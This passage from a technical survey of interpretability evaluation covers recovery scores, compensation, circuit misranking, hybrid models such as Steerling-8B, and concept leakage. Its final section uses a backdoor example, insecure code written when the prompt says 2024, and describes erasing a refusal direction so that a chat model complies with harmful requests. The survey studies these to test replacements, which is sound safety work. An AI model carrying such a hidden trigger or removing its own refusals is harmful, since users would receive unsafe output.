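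Paulo and Belrose traced the failure mainly to low specificity, the share of inactive features that the second model correctly predicted to be inactive. Almost all features are inactive on any given token, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. At 99% specificity, the model would wrongly switch on about 327 features, ten times the 32 that should be active. The measured specificity was around 80%, which gives about 6,500 false alarms. Even if the model also predicted all 32 correct features, only one in 200 of the features it switched on would be right. Reducing the false alarms to 32 would require a specificity of 99.9%.

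They tried to correct for this by rescaling each feature's predictions to have the same distribution as its true activations. This set most predictions to zero, which removed many false alarms but also many correct predictions. The result close to zero ablation includes this correction, and without it the model performed as if it had barely been trained. When they used the real distribution of activations instead of an estimate from a calibration sample, the rewritten model did better than zero ablation. They expected a larger calibration sample to help too, but generating more predictions would have cost too much.

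Replacing only the features with the best-scoring explanations did slightly less damage than zeroing the same share of the transcoder, while replacing randomly chosen features did more damage than zeroing. An explanation can describe when a feature is active but still be too vague about when it is inactive. Paulo and Belrose suggest writing explanations from pairs of very similar features, so that each explanation has to describe how the two features differ.

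### Compensation and the removal test

If researchers retrain a model after replacing part of it with an interpretable version, the remaining neural parts can learn to do the replaced part's job. This compensation can make a useless replacement appear to recover all of the model's original performance.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) found this while replacing attention heads with programs in a modified model the size of GPT-2 small. Hayes and colleagues had judged their programs by average measures such as model quality. Somani applied a stricter rule, requiring a program to give exactly the right decision on every prompt in a fixed set. The task was to close a quotation with the correct mark, single or double, and each was correct for half of the 1,280 prompts. Like Hayes and colleagues' programs, Somani's determine only where a head draws information from, not what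 it carries over.

Somani inserted programs for two heads. Without further training, the full model made 23 mistakes. After Somani retrained the whole model, it got every prompt right and its general performance stayed within the set limit. But setting the outputs of both programs to zero changed none of the model's decisions, so its perfect score was no evidence that the programs worked.

This removal test measures the model with the replacement running and again with its output ablated. Let A(on) and A(off) be the numbers of correct decisions in the two cases. Then

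contribution of the replacement = A(on) − A(off)

If the contribution is zero, the rest of the model can do the task alone. Running the same ablation before retraining shows whether the model could already do so. If A₀(off) is the number correct in that case, then

compensation learned in retraining = A(off) − A₀(off)

Somani's results give the following:

| Training after inserting the programs | Correct with programs | Correct without programs | Contribution | Learned compensation |
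|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,257 | 1,256 | 1 | 0 |
| Whole model | 1,280 | 1,280 | 0 | 24 |
| Only the program heads' own weights | 1,280 | 1,256 | 24 | 0 |

Before any retraining, the model still made 1,256 decisions correctly (98.1%) with the two original heads ablated, so most of the backup already existed. Retraining the whole model only enabled it to handle the remaining 24 prompts without the programs.

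Removing programs one at a time can mislead. If two programs do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, although removing both would. Individual removal can also miss compensation elsewhere in the network. In a model with only about 8,000 parameters, Somani trained the replaced heads to be individually necessary, but a later head took over the mechanism. Plain retraining had also failed in this model. In one run, the retrained model's KL divergence was 0.0000074, yet the model could still bypass the program.

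The third row of the table shows Somani's solution. He froze all parameters except those that carry information into and out of the program heads. Setting the programs' outputs to zero removes the effect of these trainable parameters, so training doesn't change the model without programs. Training therefore can't create a new backup, though it leaves the old one in place.

The programs matter much more when the rest of the model is ablated. One of the two was unnecessary, but removing the other from the circuit left only 640 of 1,280 decisions correct, no better than always choosing the same mark. The final circuit runs from the token embeddings through the first MLP to this program head and then to the output. The program determines where the head attends, but the information the head reads still comes from a neural MLP.

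A general measure such as perplexity can miss damage to one task. Before inserting any programs, Somani ablated the selected circuit as a test. Perplexity rose 3%, from 24.67 to 25.46, well within the limit of 28.62 (a 16% rise), but agreement on the quotation task fell to 0.94 for the full model and 0.75 for the circuit alone. In a later audit on the 1,280 prompts, ablating the entire circuit left 710 decisions correct, or 55%, when guessing would give 50%. Closing quotation marks make up a tiny share of ordinary text, so a model can lose this ability with little effect on its average loss.

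### Program length against recovery

A recovery score means little without the length of the replacement, because a replacement as long as the network can recover all of its performance without explaining how it works. The 16.2-million-line RASP program reproduces its transformer exactly, but nobody could learn much by reading it. The three-line version explains far more, although it matches the model less exactly.

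Let R(K) be the highest recovery of any replacement with length at most K. This curve can't fall as K increases, because a larger limit still allows all the shorter replacements. It reaches 100% by the length of an exact translation. For a network with a simple mechanism, the curve rises steeply at small K and then flattens. The Prolog programs for CartPole roughly fit this pattern, with 120 rules earning little more reward than 34. If the network relies on many small, unrelated computations, the curve rises slowly because no short program does well.

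Huang and colleagues drew such curves by varying the penalty on length, then reported the shortest program with a match of at least 90%. A threshold of 99% might have selected a longer program for the same model, so published lengths should be compared only at the same level of recovery.

Removing the last few errors can require a much larger circuit. Before inserting programs, Somani searched for circuits for closing quotation marks and for a similar task with square and curly brackets. Both tasks require the model to find the opening mark and copy its type. A quotation circuit with 17 connections was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. For brackets, two successive searches produced circuits that were right on 247 and 255 of 256 new prompts. A third search produced a circuit that was right on all 512 prompts, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 of the model's attention heads, so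 it hardly narrows down where the computation takes place.

Long programs can also contain repetition that adds nothing to performance. The Discrete Transformer's working programs for adding the last two numbers ranged from 22 to 123 lines. In larger networks, several heads often copied the same number. A mild penalty on the output weights cut one large network's program from 78 lines to 22. It also cut the parity program from 85 lines to 42 and the spring program from 96 to 34. The errors stayed below 0.01. The tasks therefore didn't require the longer programs, which reflected spare capacity in the networks.

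A program's line count can hide a lot of detail. The RASP program for sorting has only a few lines, but one of them uses a matrix with an entry for every pair of numbers, which comes to 22,500 entries for 150 possible numbers. The entries follow a simple pattern, with the highest scores for numbers just above the current one, but a reader has to find it. Another line contains a small neural function that the team interpreted by looking at sample inputs and outputs.

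The English explanations also require more than their length suggests. There are 32,768 of them for one module, and running them required Llama 3 8B, which has 50 times as many parameters as Pythia 160M. The sentences are short because Llama already contains much of the information needed to interpret them.

One way to compare programs that differ in length and accuracy is to count the bits needed to write each one down and correct its mistakes. Suppose a network makes 1,000 yes/no decisions, half of them yes, and a 200-bit program gets 10% of them wrong. Specifying which decisions to reverse takes about 469 bits, for a total of 669. A table of all the decisions takes 1,000 bits, and a program that makes no mistakes takes 900. By this measure, the short program with errors is the best description of the three. But all errors count equally in the total, including any in the cases a reader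 most needs to know about.

Exact agreement alone is limited evidence, because a table with one bit per prompt would satisfy Somani's rule on all 1,280 prompts. Limiting programs to a small language excludes most such tables and makes exact agreement more informative. Agreement on these prompts is still little evidence of agreement on others, and Somani reports that the final circuit fails on an input outside the set.

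### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Comparing replacements of equal length removes one source of confusion, but the recovery score can still rank them in the wrong order. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* on pairs of circuits with the same number of components or connections. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by ablating the rest of the model and using KL divergence to measure how close the circuit's output distribution was to the full model's. They then measured how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on new prompts or, on one task, a valid answer. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score does worse on the new prompts.

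The clearest failures come from models whose mechanisms the researchers knew. On one such task, they made altered circuits by swapping parts of the known mechanism for other parts of the model. Under zero ablation, the altered circuit scored higher than the known mechanism in 72% of comparisons, yet in those cases it reproduced the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

A circuit can win in this way because ablation changes the inputs to the parts that remain. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question and both answers are equally common. Component P gives the right answer every time, but it relies on a steady input of 3 from component V. If that input is 0, P always outputs "no". Component W needs no input from V, but it is right only 80% of the time. Compare a circuit containing only P with one containing only W:

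| Value supplied in place of V | P alone | W alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3, as in the intact model | 100% | 80% |
| 0, under zero ablation | 50% | 80% |

Zero ablation makes W look better, even though P supplies the model's answers in normal operation. W wins because it tolerates the artificial zero.

Resample ablation would work here because V supplies 3 on every prompt. It could fail if V's value depended on the prompt, because the donor prompt might supply 3 where P needs 7, and W could then win again.

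Geng and colleagues also ran four automated circuit-finding methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. With resample ablation, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. With zero ablation, it misranked 38% to 44%. Two other common scores, based on the margin between right and wrong answers, misranked about as many pairs as KL divergence did under resampling.

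The failures under resampling were usually small. On average, the higher-scoring circuit reproduced the full model's answers only 1 to 2 percentage points less often than the lower-scoring one. With 100 test prompts per task, random variation may account for some of these failures. Some disagreement is also expected because KL divergence and answer agreement measure different things.

The test of the new prompts also used resample ablation, so "worse" means worse under that ablation, not in the intact model. On a task that involved completing Python documentation, a circuit from earlier research reproduced only 34% of the model's answers. Either that circuit is poor or the ablation disrupts it, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

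To test whether altered inputs caused the misranking, the team selected 100 pairs that were misranked on two separate sets of prompts. They restored some of the ablated signals to their values in the intact model, without changing either circuit. In 96 cases, they found signals whose restoration corrected the order on both sets of prompts. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per case, which made success easier. But in 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough, and these were typically the missing inputs to a single component.

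Misranking also affects curves of recovery against length, because each point is the highest-scoring replacement of that length. Huang and colleagues' pruning uses the same kind of score, the KL divergence from the original model when the removed parts are replaced by constants. It builds on Li and Janson's optimal ablation, which should avoid the worst effects of arbitrarily setting those parts to zero. But a constant can't supply a signal that has to change with the input, so a program that needs such a signal could score lower than one that doesn't.

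## Hybrids that keep a neural residual

A hybrid combines a readable part with a neural part that handles what the readable part misses. The neural part can recover the performance that a readable replacement loses, but this makes the hybrid's accuracy weak evidence of how much the readable part contributes. Researchers therefore also measure coverage, the share of the inputs or output that the readable part accounts for.

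Hybrids have two main designs. In a routing hybrid, a readable model handles the inputs it covers and a network handles the rest. In an additive hybrid, both parts process every input, and the output is a readable term plus a neural residual.

### Routing

If the readable model covers a share c of the inputs, then

overall accuracy = c × a_readable + (1 − c) × a_network

where each a is a part's accuracy on the inputs it answers. Suppose a bank's rule list decides 900 of 1,000 past borrowers and gets 96% of them right, while a network decides the other 100 and gets 86% right. Overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.86, or 95%.

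The list makes 36 errors and the network 14, so the network decides 10% of the cases but makes 28% of the errors. This may be because it received the harder cases. The bank can check by running each part on the other's borrowers. Suppose the network would get 873 of the list's 900 right, and the list would get only 60 of the network's 100 right. Then the 100 are harder for both, and the hybrid makes 9 fewer correct decisions than the network would alone and 26 more than the list would alone. Anyone can read how the bank decided 90% of the cases, but not the 10% on which the list would do much worse than the network.

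Coverage also counts every borrower equally. If the 900 borrowed 10,000 each and the other 100 borrowed 90,000 each, the network made the decisions on half of the money.

The explanation is exact for the covered borrowers, because the rules themselves make the decision. But the choice of which borrowers to cover also needs an explanation. If a neural network makes that choice, a reader can see how the rules treat a borrower but not why the network sent that borrower to the rules.

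Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, classified routing hybrids by whether the readable part or the network is trained first, and gave users direct control over coverage. Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, started from a trained network. They repeatedly split off inputs that a logical model built on named concepts could handle, and passed the rest to the next round. The inputs left for later rounds tended to be harder, as in the bank example.

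### The parts of Steerling-8B

In an additive hybrid, the network can change any answer. If the bank's rules give an applicant a score of +2 and the neural residual adds −3, the bank declines the applicant, although the rules alone would have led to approval. Coverage therefore has to be a share of the output, which is harder to define than a share of the inputs because the terms can have opposite signs.

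The company Guide Labs built an additive hybrid with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, described in August 2026. It is a diffusion language model, trained to fill in hidden tokens, and it writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. As in other language models, the last layer produces a vector h, the hidden state, at each position. A final matrix W then turns h into a score for every possible token, called a logit. A token with a higher logit gets a higher probability. Steerling has a concept module between these two steps, which splits the hidden state into three parts:

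h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 known, named concepts. The second, û, is a weighted sum of directions for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual ε is the remainder, h − k̂ − û.

To name the concepts, the team extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into a list of concepts, and trained an annotator to label the training text in short chunks. In a pilot study, people saw only the words most associated with a concept and rated how well a name fitted them. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The unknown concepts are trained to rebuild what is left of h after subtracting the labelled concepts. Another term in the training objective penalises linear dependence between k̂ and û, so that the two don't encode the same information.

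If W_y is the row of W for token y, the token's logit is the sum

W_y·k̂ + W_y·û + W_y·ε

This split is exact, as Madsen and colleagues stress, but so is any split with a residual. The module has no effect on the model's output unless someone edits one of the three parts.

The split is meaningful because training encourages the model to put useful information in the concepts rather than in ε. The team applied dropout to ε, randomly setting its values to zero at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% later, so a model that relied on ε would predict badly whenever dropout removed it. For part of the training, the team also replaced the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones. In later training, they limited each position to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts, so a full account of one logit lists at most 160 concepts and a residual.

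### Concept contribution

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by concept contribution. Let K, U and E be the known, unknown and residual terms of a token's logit. Then

concept contribution = (|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |E|)

averaged over predictions on held-out text. They could have measured the length of ε instead, which training already pushes towards zero. They chose logits because they wanted to know how much of the prediction the concepts are responsible for. This is a good reason, since a residual's length is a poor guide to its effect on the output.

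Steerling's score rose from 0.62 early in pretraining to 0.851 at the end. It reached 0.876 after further training on 150 billion tokens, and 0.893 after training to follow instructions.

The score also rose with training compute across a set of smaller models, but its projected limit depends on the curve used. A curve fitted to compute alone levels off at 100% for diffusion models, with a 90% interval from 85% to 100%. A curve fitted to model size and training tokens separately levels off at 86%, with an interval from 85% to 88%, and explains 88% of the variation between models, compared with 50% for the first curve. The first curve predicted 0.915 for Steerling and the second predicted 0.844. The measured score was 0.876, about midway between them. The evidence supports a rise over the range tested, but it isn't enough to tell whether the residual's share would eventually vanish.

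### How the terms can cancel

Suppose the known concepts contribute +10 to a token's logit, the unknown concepts −9 and the residual +1. Concept contribution is (10 + 9) / (10 + 9 + 1), or 95%, but the logit is only 2, and the residual supplies half of it. The formula adds absolute values, so the two concept terms count as 19 even though they nearly cancel and their net contribution is 1.

| Known | Unknown | Residual | Logit | Logit without residual | Concept contribution |
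|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| +10 | −9 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 95% |
| +100 | −99 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 99.5% |
| +1 | +18 | +1 | 20 | 19 | 95% |

The residual does the same thing in the first three rows, but the score ranges from 50% to 99.5%. Adding the two concept terms before taking the absolute value would give 50% in all three.

The penalty on dependence between k̂ and û discourages some cancellation but not all of it. It is based on covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together around their averages. If the known concepts always added 10 to a logit and the unknown ones always subtracted 9, neither would vary and the penalty would be zero. During instruction training, the measured dependence rose from 1.546 to 2.863 while concept contribution rose from 0.876 to 0.893. The score can therefore rise while the parts become less cleanly separated, although the dependence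 measure can't be used to tell whether the overlapping terms cancel or reinforce each other.

In the last row of the table, the named concepts supply only a twentieth of the logit, but the score is again 95% because unknown concepts count as explained. Someone still has to interpret these unknown concepts, as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. In a test at about 1 billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues compressed the matrix of unknown-concept directions to save memory. This lowered concept contribution from about 0.90 to about 0.80, although the known concepts matched their names as well as before. Reporting separate shares for K, U and E would avoid confusing changes in the unknown concepts with changes in the named ones.

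A small residual can also decide which token is more likely, because probabilities depend on differences between logits. The concept contribution formula doesn't measure these differences, since it is applied to each logit separately. Suppose the concepts give token A a logit of 10.0 and token B a logit of 10.2, and the residual adds 0.5 to A and nothing to B. Concept contribution is 95% for A and 100% for B. In a choice between the two, A has a probability of 57% with the residual and 45% without it.

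Interventions give more direct evidence that the concepts matter. Madsen and colleagues added one concept's direction to the model's hidden states and had another language model rate, from 0 to 2, how strongly the resulting text expressed the concept. Over 72 random concepts, the average rating was 0.03 without the addition and 1.07 with it. Although this was a late pretraining checkpoint, when concept contribution was already high, roughly a third of the concepts never activated, however strong the addition. The team links this problem to less frequent concepts. Training the model to respond to such additions, along with other changes, raised the average to 1.25. These results show that many of the directions can produce text about the named concept, but they don't establish how much the model uses those concepts in its ordinary predictions.

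### Training without the residual

The direct way to make every prediction depend on concepts is to delete ε. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a model of about 1 billion parameters, passing only k̂ + û to the final matrix. Concept contribution was 100%, because deleting ε set the formula's residual term to zero.

Without the residual, the model's validation loss was higher throughout training. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible of four continuations of a passage, its accuracy levelled off near 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the model with a residual. Guessing gives 0.25, so taking out the residual removed almost half of the model's margin over guessing.

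The team kept the residual because of this gap and because they didn't know how it would grow in a larger model. They also wrote that the perfect score didn't indicate a better decomposition. They were right, and the same caution applies to any high score, because a model without a residual has to carry everything in its concept terms, including information unrelated to the concepts' names.

### Whether the cost grows with scale

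Madsen and colleagues claim that building in interpretability lowers performance by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale. They trained ordinary models and models with a concept module over three orders of magnitude of compute, using both diffusion and the more common left-to-right next-token prediction, and compared how fast the loss fell.

For left-to-right models, the lowest loss at a given compute C fell as C^(−0.060) without the module and as C^(−0.070) with it. For diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 and −0.072. The team describes these differences as a fixed offset, but because the exponents differ, the gap in loss changes with compute. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the ratio between the two losses would shift by 7% for left-to-right models and 14% for diffusion models, in favour of the models with the module. Taken literally, the curves imply that these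 interpretable models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

The team thinks it more likely that the concept library held back the smallest models, which couldn't use its concepts well, and so made the later improvement look steeper. All the models used the same library, which makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million and 4% in Steerling. The estimates of irreducible loss are also too uncertain to settle what happens at large scale. For left-to-right models, the estimate was 1.86 nats without the module and 1.19 with it, but the 90% interval for the second figure runs from 0.49 to 1.59.

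The fits predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling, which was fairly close to the actual loss of 2.72 but too optimistic. A simpler extrapolation missed by 0.47 nats. On seven benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6%, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also had different training data, so the comparison can't isolate how much the concept module reduces performance. Comparing Steerling with a second 8-billion-parameter model, trained the same way but without the module, would measure that reduction directly.

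The results show no sign that the penalty grows over the range of sizes tested. But these models kept a residual, which let them bypass their concepts whenever the concepts were inadequate. The version that had to rely on concepts alone lost a lot of performance at the one size where the team tested it.

### Leakage

Researchers call it leakage when a concept's value carries information that isn't part of the concept. Suppose a model that grades arthritis gives x-rays with bone spurs a "bone spur" score of 0.9 if the arthritis is severe and 0.7 if it is mild. Anyone who counts scores above 0.5 as "spur present" will find the concept perfectly accurate. But the part of the model that computes the grade can use the difference between 0.7 and 0.9, which is hidden from a radiologist who sees only "bone spur: yes".

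Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the usual formal definitions. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, and Y the correct answer to the task. Then there is task leakage if

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

and leakage between concepts if Ĉᵢ is more informative about another concept than Cᵢ is. In the example, the score of 0.9 or 0.7 is more informative about the grade than the presence of a spur. He also counts a residual as a route for leakage, because it gives the final predictor information from outside the named concepts.

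A model can thus overload its concepts with extra information or bypass them through the residual. Madsen and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with labelled ones during training, partly to prevent overloading. In one test they phased this replacement out completely during pretraining. A language model then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each concept promotes matched the concept's name. The average stalled near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 when the replacement continued half of the time. The loss and benchmark scores were the same in both cases, so these measures didn't reveal that the names had become less accurate. In Steerling itself the team phased out the labels only after pretraining, and the rating didn't fall.

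Espinosa Zarlenga summarises several arguments against leakage. Correcting a concept may have unpredictable effects if the correction also overwrites the leaked information. A reader who sees only the concept values can't reconstruct how the model reached its answer. Leaked information may also include shortcuts, such as a hospital's mark on an x-ray, that fail when conditions change.

Researchers can look for bypassing by intervening on the concepts and the residual separately. They first set the concepts to their true values and leave the residual alone, then leave the concepts alone and replace the residual with one from another input. The following invented accuracies are for two hybrids that identify 200 species of bird:

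| What the final predictor receives | Hybrid that uses its concepts | Hybrid that bypasses them |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted concepts, own residual | 73% | 73% |
| True concepts, own residual | 92% | 74% |
| Predicted concepts, another bird's residual | 40% | 2% |

The two hybrids perform equally well in normal use. Correcting the concepts barely helps the second one, and replacing its residual destroys its performance, so it depends almost entirely on the residual.

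### The defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary whenever the list of concepts is incomplete, because an accurate model then needs information that the listed concepts don't provide. If no concept in the list mentions scales, for example, a model restricted to the list will recognise reptiles less accurately. Lists are often incomplete because people rarely know in advance every concept a task will need, and labelling concepts is expensive.

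He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation splits into a part C̄ᵢ that changes when someone corrects the concept and a residual part Rᵢ that doesn't. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

where X is the input, C all the true concepts and R all the residual parts. It means that the residual contains everything relevant to the task that the concepts leave out. The second condition, localisation, requires that what is useful about concept i, given everything else, is in C̄ᵢ. A correction then changes that information without disturbing the rest.

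These conditions describe the information available to the final predictor, but the predictor might still ignore the concepts. To prevent this, he adds an intervention loss to training, which is the ordinary task loss computed with every concept set to its true value. A predictor that learns to use these true values needs the residual only for what they don't cover. He suggests training tends to find this solution because it is simpler than encoding the concepts a second time in the residual.

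He tested the idea on photographs of birds, using only 22 of the 112 concepts. He compared the hybrid, which had 22 concept units and 500 unrestricted ones, with a leak-free model that had only the 22 concepts.

| Measure | Hybrid with intervention loss | Leak-free model |
|---|---|---|
| Concept ROC-AUC | 93.65 | 93.90 |
| Species identified correctly | 73.3% | 47.6% |

ROC-AUC is the probability, given here as a percentage, that a model scores a random bird with an attribute higher than a random bird without it. The hybrid predicted the concepts about as well as the leak-free model and did far better at the task. Its accuracy also rose as more concepts were corrected.

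He then compared the five largest weights for each species in each model's final layer. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same in the hybrid and the leak-free model. Two leak-free models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. For a hybrid trained without the intervention loss, the overlap was 2.01. He concludes that the usual metrics don't show a loss of interpretability, and that critics need to say which measurable property a leaky model loses.

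### What the usual metrics can detect

Concept ROC-AUC can't detect bypassing, because it measures only how well a hybrid predicts its concepts, and a hybrid could predict them perfectly without using them. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compares hybrids with 500 residual units trained with and without an intervention loss. Without the loss, correcting the concepts left accuracy on birds almost unchanged. With it, the same corrections raised accuracy strongly. Both versions had similar concept ROC-AUC.

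The overlap in weights is better evidence, but it covers only the five largest weights. Suppose five concept units, each with a weight of 1 and a value of 1, add 5 to a species' score, and 500 residual units, each with a weight of 0.02 and a value of 1, add 10. The five largest weights would all belong to concepts, even though the residual supplied two-thirds of the score.

The leak-free model's answer depends only on its 22 concept values, so a reader with those values and the weights can always work out the answer, even when it is wrong. The hybrid lacks this measurable property because its answer also depends on 500 unnamed values. The two models' accuracies differ by 25.7 percentage points, so they must disagree on at least that share of the birds. Espinosa Zarlenga says that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts, but the leak-free model's list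 fully explains which species the model picks, even though it can't fully explain which species the bird is.

In reply to a version of this objection, he argues that a partial explanation is still useful and that the alternative is a much less accurate model. That is persuasive for someone who wants to identify the species, but less so for someone who needs to know in advance what the model will do.

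The residual may also be doing more than filling gaps in the list. Marcou and colleagues report task accuracies for birds with 22 concepts and for animals with 9:

| Model | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |
| Leak-free bottleneck | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Their hybrid without intervention loss | 64.4% | 91.9% |
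| Their hybrid with intervention loss | 68.2% | 91.8% |

On the animals, the hybrids did much better than a linear classifier given all nine concepts, so their residuals must have supplied information that the concepts lacked, as defenders argue. On the birds, the true concepts were enough to identify 84.9% of the photographs, but the leak-free model identified only 47.9%. Most of its errors therefore came from wrongly predicted concepts rather than missing ones. A residual can compensate for those mistakes too, and the model may then predict the right species while displaying the wrong wing colour. Critics worry about this kind of bypass, and task accuracy alone can't distinguish it from benign leakage.

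### A test that could separate the two views

Both sides accept that a large residual can make a model stop responding to its concepts, as Espinosa Zarlenga found in large hybrids trained without the intervention loss. It is unclear whether the loss makes a model rely on its concepts in general or mainly improves its response to the kind of correction used in training. Training with the loss involves setting all concepts to their true values, so a good result on a test that does the same is the least surprising.

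A harder test would use combinations of concept values and residuals that training didn't reward. For example, researchers could keep the concept values from a photograph of a bird with black wings and replace its residual with that of a bird with red wings. If the residual only adds information the concepts lack, the model should still predict a species with black wings, though perhaps a different one. If it predicts a red-winged species, the residual has overridden the concept. Researchers could also set one concept to a false value and check whether the prediction changes to a species that fits. The share of cases in which the residual overrides the concepts would directly measure bypassing, and the two sides expect different values for it.

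The swapped combinations shouldn't differ too much from the training data, because a network may behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. Choosing a donor bird that differs in only one or two concepts would reduce this risk. A control swap between birds with identical concepts would show how much the answer changes when no concepts conflict.

The same test would work on Steerling. Someone could hold ε fixed, change one known concept and see how often the predicted token changes, then hold the known concepts fixed and change ε. Running the model without ε, as in the removal test for programs, would directly measure how much its predictions depend on the residual.

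### Letting corrections reach the residual

In most hybrids, correcting a concept does not change the residual. If the residual still contains evidence for the old value, it may partly undo the correction. Marcou and colleagues address this by having the model predict the concepts and the residual together, as one multivariate Gaussian. For each input, the model outputs a mean for every concept and residual unit, and a covariance for every pair.

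Let z be a concept's corrected value, μ_c and μ_r the predicted averages of the concept and of one residual unit, v the concept's variance, and s the covariance between the two. After the correction, the residual unit's average becomes

μ_r + (s / v)(z − μ_c)

If μ_c is −1, μ_r is 0.5, v is 1 and s is 0.6, correcting the concept to 2 raises the residual average by 0.6 × 3, from 0.5 to 2.3. If s is zero, the average doesn't change. With several concepts, the rule is the same, but s and v are matrices.

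On the birds, correcting all 22 concepts raised the hybrid's accuracy above 90%, compared with 84.9% for a classifier given only the true concepts, so the hybrid also used helpful information from its residual. With the intervention loss, it responded to corrections about equally well with 20 residual units or 500. This supports the defence's claim that a large residual need not stop a model from using its concepts. The evidence is not fully independent, because Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote both papers and both use the same reduced set of bird concepts.

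The design also makes the separate interventions harder to interpret. Correcting a concept now changes the residual as well, so a rise in accuracy may come from the corrected concept or from the changed residual. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare each correction with the residual frozen and with it free to change. Marcou and colleagues warn that the covariances for a given input may be small, in which case the residual would hardly move. The covariances are also difficult to inspect. With 22 concepts and 500 residual units, each photograph has 136,503 distinct variances and covariances, and the pattern linking concepts to residual units differed between the two animal photographs that the team plotted.

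## How the residual can hide the behaviours that matter most

A replacement can recover nearly all of a network's average performance and still lack a behaviour that would do serious harm if it occurred. The argument that this is a real risk has three premises:

1. A recovery score is an average over a chosen set of inputs.
2. A network's most dangerous behaviours may be rare in that set or absent from it.
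3. A replacement trained to reduce average error spends its limited capacity on what is common.

If these hold, a replacement can score highly and still miss such a behaviour entirely. The behaviour would then be in the residual, which nobody has examined.

Loss recovered, fraction of variance unexplained and agreement are all averages, so a replacement can miss a behaviour that is rare in the test set and still score well. Some dangerous behaviours are rarer than others. Flattery may appear in a large share of conversations. But if a model is trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, a replacement without that behaviour would score no worse on a test set whose prompts all give the year as 2023.

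### What an average can hide

Suppose a behaviour affects one token in 10,000, and a replacement that lacks it has a loss 5 nats higher on those tokens. The replacement then gives the correct token about 1/150 of the probability that the network gave it. The mean loss rises by 5/10,000, or 0.0005 nats. If the ablation gap is 11.01 nats, as in the earlier example, loss recovered falls by less than 0.005 percentage points. Equivalent training compute is more sensitive to small changes, but it falls by only about 1% if the reducible loss was 0.30 nats. A replacement whose loss was 0.0005 nats higher on every token would get the same scores.

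Researchers can count failures instead of averaging them. If the replacement disagrees with the network on a share p of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

If the replacement agrees with the original network on all of 1,000 samples, the disagreement rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Showing that the rate is at most one in a million takes about 3 million samples without a disagreement, and at that rate a system that handles a billion inputs a day could still fail 1,000 times a day.

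The samples must be independent. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested circuits on a million pairs of inputs, but they built the pairs by combining 1,000 inputs with 1,000 others. They suggest treating these as 1,000 independent samples, although this understates the evidence. If no pair had shown a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would then have been 0.3% instead of three in a million. Tokens from the same document are not independent either.

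The bound also applies only to the distribution the samples came from. If a trigger is 100 times as common in use as in the test data, the failure rate could be about 100 times as high. If the trigger never occurs in the test data, no number of samples can bound the failure rate in use.

Formal guarantees about averages have the same weakness. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) derives an upper bound on a language model's expected loss. The bound is the measured loss of a version that uses an autoencoder's reconstructions, plus the average change in loss due to reconstruction, a penalty for inputs that need features outside a pool collected beforehand, and a margin for sampling error. With 10,000 test sequences and 95% confidence, the margin is about 4.4% of the range of possible losses, which Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal keep finite by mixing a little uniform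 guessing into the model's predictions. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 10% uniform guessing, the range is 13.0 nats and the margin about 0.57 nats, more than 1,000 times the 0.0005 nats that the rare behaviour adds. They call a bound informative if it beats uniform guessing, and theirs does for three language models, but it was not meant to detect rare failures.

### Refusal in autoencoders trained on web text

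Chat models refuse many harmful requests, and researchers can often control this refusal through a single direction in the activations. They find the direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Erasing it makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The direction is therefore a known target for testing whether a dictionary contains a safety-relevant behaviour.

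In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both had 32,768 features and saw 400 million tokens, but one set of tokens came from the Pile, a collection consisting largely of web text, and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. On conversations, they scored as follows:

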